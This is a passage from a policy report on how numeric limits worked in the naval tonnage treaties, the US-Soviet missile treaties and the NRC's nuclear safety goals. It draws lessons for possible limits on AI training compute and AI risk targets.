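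Navies soon used the treaty's wording to get around its limits. Torpedo protection works best with layers of liquid, which are heavy. In its Nelson-class battleships, Britain used water that could also serve as reserve boiler water, which did not count towards a ship's tonnage. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to be lighter than that and escape the limit on carriers. The ship was too small to work well, and Japan later enlarged it. When two American carrier conversions came out above their limit of 33,000 tons, the United States claimed an extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for modernising existing ships.

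Some governments gave false figures. Hall reports that Japan's Nachi and Atago classes, declared at 10,000 tons, displaced some 3,000 tons more. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were well over 11,000 tons, and its Littorio-class battleships exceeded 40,000 when the limit was 35,000. Each government had to tell the others the displacement and main dimensions of its new ships, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them. An AI developer that reported its own training compute could similarly understate it, and would have similar reasons to argue about which operations count.

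Germany faced a separate limit of 10,000 tons under the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Its engineers saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines, and produced the Deutschland class, with 11-inch guns. These "pocket battleships" outgunned every treaty cruiser and could outrun most battleships, although they too ended up heavier than 10,000 tons. France responded with two fast battleships of the Dunkerque class, and Italy responded to those with the Littorios, so a limit meant to keep the German navy weak helped to restart battleship building in Europe.

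### The repair of 1930

After a conference in Geneva failed in 1927, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London in 1930 to limit their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with separate totals for cruisers with 8-inch guns and those with smaller ones. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Britain cancelled three treaty cruisers, and the United States agreed to complete no more than 15 of its planned 23 before 1936, as the head of the British Admiralty told Parliament (Papers Past's *Treaty Results*). Hall judges that Britain and the United States had been close to a cruiser race, and that the agreement let them keep their forces largely unchanged until 1934.

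Under a limit on total tonnage, a navy can have more ships if it builds smaller ones. Britain wanted many ships, so it went back to cruisers of about 5,000 to 7,000 tons with 6-inch guns. But Japan built the large Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, just within the definition of a light cruiser, and refitted the ships with 8-inch guns once the limits had lapsed. The United States and Britain responded by building large cruisers with 6-inch guns. Designers kept finding new gaps in the rules as negotiators closed old ones, and the same thing happened later under missile treaties that counted launchers.

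The 10,000-ton limit also lasted longer than the reason for choosing it. In April 1930 the British government told Parliament that two of the four Hawkins-class ships could be replaced in 1934 and 1935, according to Hansard (1930), the official record of debates. At a second London conference in 1936, the remaining powers lowered the maximum for new cruisers to 8,000 tons. A contemporary press report, Papers Past's *Smaller Cruisers*, noted that the Admiralty had always considered 10,000 tons excessive.

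### Would navies have built smaller cruisers without the limit?

Cruisers grew quickly after 1922, and Britain built some of its largest even though it believed they were too large. Navies seem to have treated the treaty's limit as permission to build bigger ships. Archibald Hurd, a British naval journalist, disagreed in 1927, arguing that the new cruisers would obviously have been even larger without the treaty. He pointed out that before the war Britain had 38 large cruisers averaging more than 11,000 tons, with the largest reaching 14,600.

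Hurd's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because those ships were armoured cruisers, which Britain had stopped building before the war in favour of battlecruisers. Wartime light cruisers are a fairer baseline, and they were less than half the size of treaty cruisers. Hurd also argued that there was no new race, since the main navies had 289 cruisers built or on order in 1914 and only 185 in 1926, including planned ships. But Germany's defeat and the end of Austria-Hungary account for about half of that fall, and Britain's cuts for most of the rest. Over the same period the American total rose from 25 to 37 and the Japanese from 23 to 39.

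The treaty was not the only reason for larger cruisers. The most likely future war was now in the Pacific, where ships needed long range. Navies also wanted protection against torpedoes, which adds weight. The American and Japanese navies were already planning bigger cruisers when the delegates met. The pause in battleship building probably left more money for cruisers, but that resulted from the treaty's other limits, not from the 10,000-ton figure.

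The cheating is better evidence of what navies wanted. A navy content with 8,000-ton ships would have had no reason to build one of 13,000 tons and declare it as 10,000. Japan and Italy evidently wanted larger ships than the treaty allowed. The United States probably did too. Its first heavy cruisers designed free of the limits, the Baltimore class, displaced 13,600 tons, although by then war was changing what every navy needed. Only Britain clearly built larger ships than it wanted, partly because of its rivals' ships.

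The limit therefore probably made cruisers larger in the mid-1920s than they would otherwise have been, and smaller by the late 1930s. It hastened the early increase in size because every navy could assume its rivals would build to 10,000 tons, and a smaller ship would probably lose to one of that size.

Most of the navies did not build up to their limits on total tonnage. Britain and the United States stayed well below their 1930 totals for several years. France and Italy could have started new battleships in 1927, but France did not begin one until 1932, and Italy waited until 1934. Only Japan kept close to its limits in every class. Hall attributes this restraint to tight budgets, the absence of any expected war, and hopes that the next conference would lower the limits further.

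A ceiling on the size of an AI training run would resemble the limit on each cruiser's tonnage more than the limit on a fleet's total tonnage, because a developer that stayed well below the ceiling could lose customers to a rival that trained up to it. Whether the ceiling increased the danger would depend on what developers would have built without it. The leading AI companies look more like Japan and Italy, which wanted to exceed the cruiser limit, than like Britain, which would have preferred to build smaller cruisers.

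### Japan's withdrawal

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. In January 1936 it walked out of the second London conference after the other powers refused to grant it equality, and the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of that year. Japan had prepared for this with building programmes in 1931 and 1934 that included many ships due for completion in 1937.

The dispute over the ratio was out of proportion to the tonnage involved. The gap between the 60% Japan accepted in 1922 and the 70% its navy wanted was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships. Isoroku Yamamoto, the officer who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought the ratio favoured Japan, because American industry could outbuild Japan's by far more than five to three. But many officers and nationalists took 60% as an official statement that their country was inferior. The 1930 agreement gave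 Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller ships overall and equality in submarines, but held it to about 60% in cruisers with 8-inch guns. The agreement set off a constitutional crisis in Tokyo.

Historians disagree about how harmful the numeric limits were. Hall calls the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake" because it offended Japan, weakened the Japanese politicians who favoured cooperation, and still left Britain and the United States too weak in the western Pacific. But he credits the treaties with letting Britain give up naval supremacy to the United States without a quarrel. Hoffman (1991), in *Naval Arms Control Wins*, considers them largely beneficial to the United States. The naval historian John Jordan does not regard the 1922 treaty as disastrous for any signatory, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his study of the five fleets.

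In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes arms control that also settles political conflicts from arms control that only limits weapons. At the Washington conference, the powers agreed to naval limits but also signed agreements on China and the Pacific, and Britain ended the alliance with Japan that had worried the Americans. The later conferences dealt mainly with ships. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* likewise attributes the success of 1922 to a temporary settlement of political differences among Britain, the United States and Japan.

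The timing suggests that politics mattered more than the numbers. The battleship ratio was the same in 1934 as in 1922, and the overall ratio for smaller ships, set in 1930, was more favourable to Japan. In between, the Depression had strengthened Japan's nationalists, its army had seized Manchuria, and military leaders had gained control of the government. The ratio did help them, because it ranked the parties in public and gave nationalists a grievance that anyone could understand. An equal ceiling on every AI training run would avoid such a ranking, but a treaty that divided total computing power between the United States and China would not.

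## Launcher ceilings in the US-Soviet missile treaties

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to freeze the number of launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for long-range nuclear missiles. At the start of 1979, the United States still had 1,710 launchers, the same as in 1972. But by the Pentagon's count, its stock of strategic warheads, including bombs for long-range aircraft, had grown from about 5,700 to 9,200. The Soviet stock had doubled to about 5,000. Neither government needed extra launchers for this, because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile. Warship designers had exploited gaps in the tonnage treaties, but this invention made the number of launchers a poor measure of the size of an arsenal.

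### Why the negotiators counted launchers

The freeze was part of a five-year Interim Agreement, the main limit on offensive weapons to come out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Under FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Each government would monitor the other from a distance, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide its own launchers. Both sides used satellites instead of inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Satellites could count silos and submarines, which are large and take a long time to build, but not warheads, which are hidden under a missile's nose cone.

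The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Tubes allowed if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The United States could increase its submarine launch tubes to 710 only by scrapping 54 old silos, which would leave it with 1,000 silos and the same total of 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union could have about 2,360 launchers, whether or not it added tubes.

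Nixon accepted the lower launcher ceiling because the agreement left out the weapons in which the United States led. The United States had 550 long-range bombers to the Soviet Union's 140 and already had missiles with multiple warheads. Officials defended the launcher totals by citing warheads, which the agreement did not count. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a June 1972 letter in which a White House aide assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones.

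The need to verify the agreement also affected which weapons looked acceptable. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers because they were hard to verify. The Soviet Union refused. Fixed silos were easier to count, but mobile missiles are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so their owner has less reason to fire them early in a crisis.

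### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries its warheads on a small final stage, which changes course slightly between releases so that each warhead falls on a different target. The United States deployed its first MIRVed ICBM, the three-warhead Minuteman III, in 1970. In 1971 it deployed Poseidon, a submarine missile that typically carried ten warheads. The table shows how the planned conversion to MIRVs changed the American missile force.

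| Launchers | Number | Warheads before MIRVs | Warheads after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman silos | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,100 (550 × 3 + 450) |
| Titan silos | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Submarine tubes | 656 | 656 | 5,120 (496 × 10 + 160) |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The table counts the cluster of warheads on an older submarine missile as one because it fell on a single target. The missile force could strike more than four times as many targets without any new launchers.

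The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s it had put 308 SS-18s, 150 SS-17s and 360 SS-19s into silos that had held older, mostly single-warhead missiles. The main versions of the new missiles carried up to ten, four and six warheads respectively, according to a table in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American programme. Those 818 silos could hold 5,840 warheads.

MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 silos each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all its missiles to destroy 500 silos, and the victim could retaliate with the missiles in the other 500. With ten warheads per missile, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000 silos, leaving the attacker with 800 missiles. The two countries start with equal numbers of launchers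 in both cases. According to the Defense Department's official history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed America's Minuteman force.

Lowering the ceiling could even make matters worse. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's former national security adviser, examined a Reagan administration proposal for deep cuts. The Soviets then had about 5,000 land-based warheads against 1,054 American silos, or a little under five warheads per silo. The proposal would have allowed 2,500 warheads on at most 400 launchers, which would have raised the ratio to more than six warheads per launcher and made a first strike easier to plan.

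The limit on the size of silos was also a poor proxy. Both sides could modernise their missiles as long as they did not enlarge the silos significantly, and the delegations took "significantly" to mean by more than 10–15%. But a silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume. Some new Soviet missiles also used a device that pushed them out of the silo before the main engines fired, which allowed a heavier payload. The SS-19 could lift at least four times as much as the SS-11. The Americans had asked for a common definition of a "heavy" missile, but the Soviet delegation had declined to give one.

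### What the negotiators knew

American officials foresaw this problem. In mid-1969 Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation, warned Nixon's National Security Council that leaving some weapons uncontrolled would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In a memo that June, officials estimated that 400 large Soviet missiles could carry 3,200 accurate warheads. Smith wanted to stop new launchers, MIRVs and missile defences together, but Kieninger reports that Nixon forbade him to propose this to the Soviet Union.

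The limits of satellites explain why the agreement counted launchers, but not why it didn't restrict MIRVs. A ban on deploying MIRVs would have required inspections, which the Soviet Union considered too intrusive. A ban on flight tests would not have required them, because satellites and radar could detect the tests, and neither military would rely on a weapon it had barely tested. By June 1969 the United States had tested ICBMs with MIRVs only seven times and had scheduled 21 more tests over the following year. A presidential advisory committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought that American intelligence could monitor a test ban without inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium on tests would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary.

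The two sides' offers in April 1970 had little chance of success. The United States proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each offer allowed the activity that its own side most needed. Kieninger concludes that the White House added the inspections to ensure that the Soviet Union would refuse. The United States had finished testing by that summer, after which a test ban would have left it as the only side with a proven weapon.

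MIRVs were left out mainly because the American government wanted them. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, had supported them partly because they let him resist military demands for more ICBM launchers while still covering more targets. MIRVs had therefore already been a way around a limit on American launchers before they undermined the treaty ceiling. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later called them the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up, given Congress's hostility to military spending.

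In 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about "the implications of a MIRVed world". Arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that Kissinger and everyone else involved knew what would happen. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, from early 1973, support Krepon. At the meeting, Kissinger told Nixon that the real threat came from accurate MIRV warheads, not the number of launchers. He also called the decision four years earlier not to limit American MIRVs "very wise", although he now wanted to consider limiting Soviet ones.

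A ban on MIRVs might have failed anyway. Kissinger's aide William Hyland called the refusal to ban them the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a ban and sharp limits on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. Even so, a treaty could have covered MIRVs most easily before either side had finished testing them, which was also when the leader had most to lose. The same would apply to an AI limit when one developer is ahead in a method that the limit does not count.

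### The Vladivostok ceilings

In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a second treaty. Each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles, now including long-range bombers, and could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 of them. Brezhnev dropped his demand for compensation for American nuclear forces based in Europe, and Ford accepted an equal limit on MIRVs, although the United States was years ahead in that technology. An equal split is the kind of focal point that Schelling described. But the limits were equal only for the things the parties had chosen to count, and critics such as the arms control negotiator Paul Nitze pointed out that Soviet missiles could still carry much more weight.

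Other critics said that the two leaders had approved a build-up. The overall ceiling required little change, since in early 1973 the Soviet Union had about 2,500 missiles and bombers and the United States about 2,260. The ceiling on missiles with MIRVs was even looser. The United States planned to put MIRVs on 550 Minuteman and 496 Poseidon missiles, which left room for 274 more missiles, enough for 11 of its new Trident submarines. The Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy MIRVs. A month before the meeting, Kissinger (1974) had warned in a briefing paper that equal numerical limits alone could lead to "a massive technological arms race" in features such as MIRVs.

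Ford replied that the ceilings were well below the forces each side would otherwise have built. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet Union at 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but it declared 6,612 in 1990. The treaty does not necessarily account for the whole difference, because the projections may have been too high.

The Soviet ICBM force is better evidence. The final SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed 820 ICBMs with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union stopped at 818. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments largely observed its limits for several years. In 1985 the United States stopped using a Poseidon submarine as a missile carrier to stay within the limits, and in 1986 it deliberately exceeded them. The ceilings apparently restrained both sides, but they were high enough to let each finish most of its planned build-up.

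### Repairing the count

SALT II made it possible to limit MIRVs without looking inside a missile. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The parties also capped the number of warheads on each type, generally at the highest number its owner had tested. The limit for the SS-18 was ten. The CIA had told Nixon that a missile of that size could carry 20 small warheads, although it thought 12 more likely. For 308 missiles, the cap therefore ruled out between about 600 and 3,100 extra warheads.

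START I, which George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to set a ceiling on the warheads themselves. The United States then had 10,563 warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271 under the treaty's counting rules. Each could keep 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The treaty counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type, whatever it actually carried.

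The negotiators deliberately undercounted the weapons on bombers. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although an American B-2 can carry 16 bombs. This encouraged both sides to keep more of their weapons on bombers and fewer on fast, accurate missiles. Bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets and can turn back. People usually respond to a measure in ways its designers did not want, but here the negotiators chose the rule to create this incentive.

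The New START treaty of 2010 went further and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the covered objects under its nose cone. A bomber still counted as one warhead, whatever it carried.

| Treaty | Main ceilings for each side | How it counted warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers existing or under construction | Not at all |
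| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 delivery vehicles, later 2,250, of which 1,320 with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | Cap on warheads for each missile type |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 delivery vehicles, 6,000 warheads | Agreed number for each missile type, one for many bombers |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | Actual number on each missile, one for each bomber |

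The United States and the Soviet Union took 19 years to move from a ceiling on launchers to one on warheads, and only part of the delay was technical. Inspectors could have counted warheads in 1972 if both governments had let them in, but Moscow accepted such inspections only under Gorbachev, when relations had changed. The choice of measure for AI will also depend partly on what developers and governments let others see.

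Kissinger explained in a 1983 essay that if inspectors may miss some weapons, the agreed limits have to be high enough that any violation small enough to hide would not matter. With tighter inspection, the parties can safely agree on lower limits.

### Schelling against the numbers

Thomas Schelling, whose theory of focal points supports the case for a numeric goal, became one of the sharpest critics of this kind of bargaining. In *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985–86), he complained that negotiators had turned from the character of weapons to their numbers. Krepon summarises the argument in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk piece of the same title. Schelling found most of the proposals on offensive weapons "mostly mindless", and said that nobody offered a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, apart from saving money. He would have started with which weapons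 each side should want the other to have, which he thought were those that could survive an attack and retaliate, but could not destroy the other side's forces first.

This is consistent with his earlier theory of focal points, which explains why negotiators settle on an equal split or a round number, but not whether that choice makes anyone safer. At Vladivostok the negotiators found a ceiling both sides could accept, and it allowed thousands more of the warheads that made a first strike attractive.

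Schelling also wrote that the negotiations often seemed to drive the arms race. The minutes from 1973 support this. Kissinger told Nixon that the lesson of SALT was "that we need ongoing programs", because only the American missile defence programme had brought about the first agreement. If a government expects to trade weapons away, it has a reason to start building them. Krepon notes that Washington and Moscow did not trade away such bargaining chips during SALT, and became willing to do so only about 15 years after the Interim Agreement.

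Defenders of the ceilings argue that the launcher freeze curbed the Soviet buildup. The Soviet Union was producing 200–300 new missiles a year during the talks, and in 1973 the director of the CIA told Nixon that SALT I had slowed the growth of Soviet forces. Without a ceiling, the Soviet Union might have added both MIRVs and more silos. Krepon agrees with much of Schelling's critique but thinks that numbers still matter because they show whether countries are heading in a safer or more dangerous direction.

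The historian Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Schelling judged the talks by the wrong standard. American leaders used arms control less to achieve a perfect nuclear balance than to prevent war, by settling disputes over Germany and slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. They kept improving their own weapons partly to reassure allies, who might otherwise have built their own. Cameron considers the talks a relative success at preventing war. This is a good defence of negotiating, but it gives little support for counting launchers, since other agreements could have brought the same political benefits.

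Schelling's criticism fits SALT better than the later treaties. START I limited numbers too, but its counting rules favoured bombers over missiles, which is close to what he wanted. It also gave each government regular data and inspections, so military planners had to rely less on worst-case guesses. These benefits came from the counting rules, data and inspections, and would have been much the same with a ceiling of 5,500 or 6,500 warheads.

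### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without agreed limits on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that a Kremlin spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

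Either country could now expand its deployed arsenal without building any launchers. The United States, for example, keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, although the missile was designed for three. Adding warheads to these missiles would not change the number of silos visible to satellite imaging.

In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the Russian state media report *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the same principle in 1985, six years before their countries signed a treaty limiting warheads.

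## Numerical safety goals for nuclear power

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numeric goals for the chance that a nuclear accident kills people living nearby. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to find that chance by counting them, as governments could count warships and missile silos. The NRC's goals are the closest precedent for an AI goal stated as a probability of catastrophe.

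### From a neighbour's risk to an engineer's target

The policy's general principle is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. Two numbers define this principle, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

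The 0.1% figure was a judgement, like the half-degree of tolerance behind the 2°C limit. The commissioners thought it low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

Engineers can do little with a risk stated as 1 in 2 million to someone living near the plant, so the NRC derived targets for events inside the plant. The best known is that core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The commissioners adopted this figure for a trial in 1983, left it out of the 1986 policy, and in 1990 told their staff that it was a very useful benchmark. In 1997 the staff proposed a second target of once in 100,000 reactor-years for a large release of radioactivity that begins before people nearby can evacuate.

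The two targets are consistent if the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, fails early in at most a tenth of core-damage accidents. To keep a neighbour's risk of death below 1 in 2 million, a large early release must have less than a 5% chance of killing the average person within a mile (1/100,000 × 5% = 1/2,000,000). Each working target is a proxy for the risk of death, and its link to that risk depends on further estimates.

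The NRC's 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define how large a release had to be to count. The staff tried to define it until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to support, and the commissioners let them stop.

The core-damage target spread more widely. In 1988 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, and regulators in many countries use these figures. They are the kind of round numbers Schelling expected people to settle on, although no treaty makes them binding.

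### Calculating the chance of core damage

Engineers estimate these probabilities using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller failures that have happened often enough to count. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a leaking pipe, and follows what happens next as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

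Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor's cooling pipes spring a small leak once in 100 years. Emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, but both draw water through the same valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks 4 times in 10,000. The fault tree gives the chance that emergency cooling fails:

(1/100 × 1/100) + 4/10,000 = 5/10,000.

If it fails, the operators can try to bring in water by another route, and they fail one time in ten. The event tree multiplies the steps:

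1/100 × 5/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 2 million per reactor-year.

A real assessment adds up thousands of such paths, but even this small example shows where to spend money. The shared valve accounts for four-fifths of the cooling failures, so adding a second valve would prevent far more of them than adding a third pump.

The example also shows that the total depends heavily on its assumptions. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two pumps assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as the same mechanic making the same mistake twice, the chance that cooling fails roughly triples. If operators under stress fail half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the risk rises another fivefold. Together they raise the answer from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 135,000, and an analyst would find it hard to show which figure was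 right. The calculation also leaves out any path to failure that nobody thought of.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bounds

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the physicist Norman Rasmussen, was the method's first full trial. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Hanauer, an official involved, as wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

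The study took three years and cost about $4 million. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. The summary went much further, estimating that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American population centre, and that a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

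After critics attacked the calculations, the NRC appointed a review committee under another physicist, Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They could not say by how much, or even whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Some of the study's assumptions made reactors look safer than they were, notably its weak treatment of failures with a common cause. Others made reactors look more dangerous, such as giving operators no credit for improvising, although they had improvised during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The committee was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as claimed.

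In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). By then the false precision had done some harm. The committee found that people had already used the study to judge whether reactors were acceptably safe, a question the study's summary had expressly left to society.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* judged that it was most likely 12 times too high, which would put the true figure near 1 in 240,000, and that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

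Two months after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for roughly 200 reactor-years since the study came out, so its estimate implied about a 1% chance of a core melt in that time. An estimate of 1 in 240,000 would have implied less than 0.1%. The accident is evidence against the view that the study was far too pessimistic, though one accident can't settle the question.

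### Checking the target against the record

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The best-known accidents damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the target rate.

However, the three at Fukushima had the same cause, a tsunami that cut off power to the cooling systems. Counting accidents instead of cores gives three in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. If reactors had met the target exactly, the expected number would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%. The record is therefore consistent with the target, but also with much better or worse performance, since the usual 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300.

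The rate also depends on what counts as core damage. Some fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Counting these accidents raises the rate to 1 in 3,300. A 70-year average also combines very different reactors. Only the Soviet Union built reactors of the Chernobyl type, and operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each major accident, so the past rate may overstate today's risk.

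To show with 95% confidence that the true accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, regulators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The 94 or so reactors in the United States would take about 320 years to accumulate them. That is too long to wait, so nobody can hold a regulator to such a goal by looking at results, and any judgment of whether the goal is met depends on the quality of the calculation.

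Plant owners do much of that calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group critical of the NRC, describes two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Initial calculations showed Watts Bar to be about 13 times more likely than its sister plant to have an accident, but recalculation showed it to be only twice as likely. The change could be due to better analysis or to the owner's wish for a better figure, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

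### What the numbers were good for

The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk was unreliable, but its ranking of hazards was useful. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances such as a loss of outside power contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, which amounted to a small leak, and the operators misread it and cut back the emergency cooling. According to an NRC history, the accident restored the study's reputation.

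Errors that make an estimate of total risk wrong can still leave the ranking of accident paths intact. If an analyst overstates every pump's chance of failure threefold, the paths that depend on one pump stay in the same order. The study also found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way, was the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor it examined. The problem had been dealt with at the reactors concerned by 1978.

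The goals also helped regulators decide when to stop adding safety requirements. Without a goal, any accident an engineer can imagine is an argument for another safety system. The 1986 policy and its working targets let the staff ask whether a proposed requirement would reduce risk enough to matter. Under guidelines from 1995, a change that cuts the chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more is clearly substantial. The staff examine smaller reductions more closely. They must also show that the benefit justifies the cost. A separate legal duty to provide adequate protection applies whatever the cost.

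In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They used the safety goals to judge whether their rules as a whole were strict enough, while each plant had to comply with the rules. The NRC still combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

There is little evidence that designers treated 1 in 10,000 as permission to accept that much risk. The industry set its own target of 1 in 100,000 for new reactors, and the NRC reports that estimated risks for new designs are at least ten times lower than for existing plants. But the industry called its target an "investment protection goal", because a core melt destroys the owner's plant even if it harms nobody outside. An AI developer might bear a smaller share of the losses from a catastrophe, or might expect to.

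The goals leave out major harms that are hard to measure. They cover deaths but not contaminated land. Radiation from the Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths, but the accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. In 2000, NRC staff had suggested adding a statement about environmental harm, but they advised against a numeric goal because they could not predict contamination well enough. In 2013, after Fukushima, the commissioners again chose to update their guidance on costs instead of considering a new goal. The 1986 policy statement has never changed, although the working targets under it have. It also excludes sabotage, because the NRC had no basis for measuring its probability. An AI goal would face the same problem with deliberate misuse, which is a large part of what people fear about AI.

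### A duty to go below the limit

British safety law addresses the fear that employers will treat a limit as permission to run any risk below it. Employers who meet every numeric limit must still reduce risks until those risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949 an appeal court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

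Suppose a measure would halve the yearly risk of death for 200 workers, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, for 20 years. It would prevent 0.2 deaths on average (200 × 1/20,000 × 20). If the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. If the measure cost £500,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, if "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit, the employer must pay up to £1.2 million for it.

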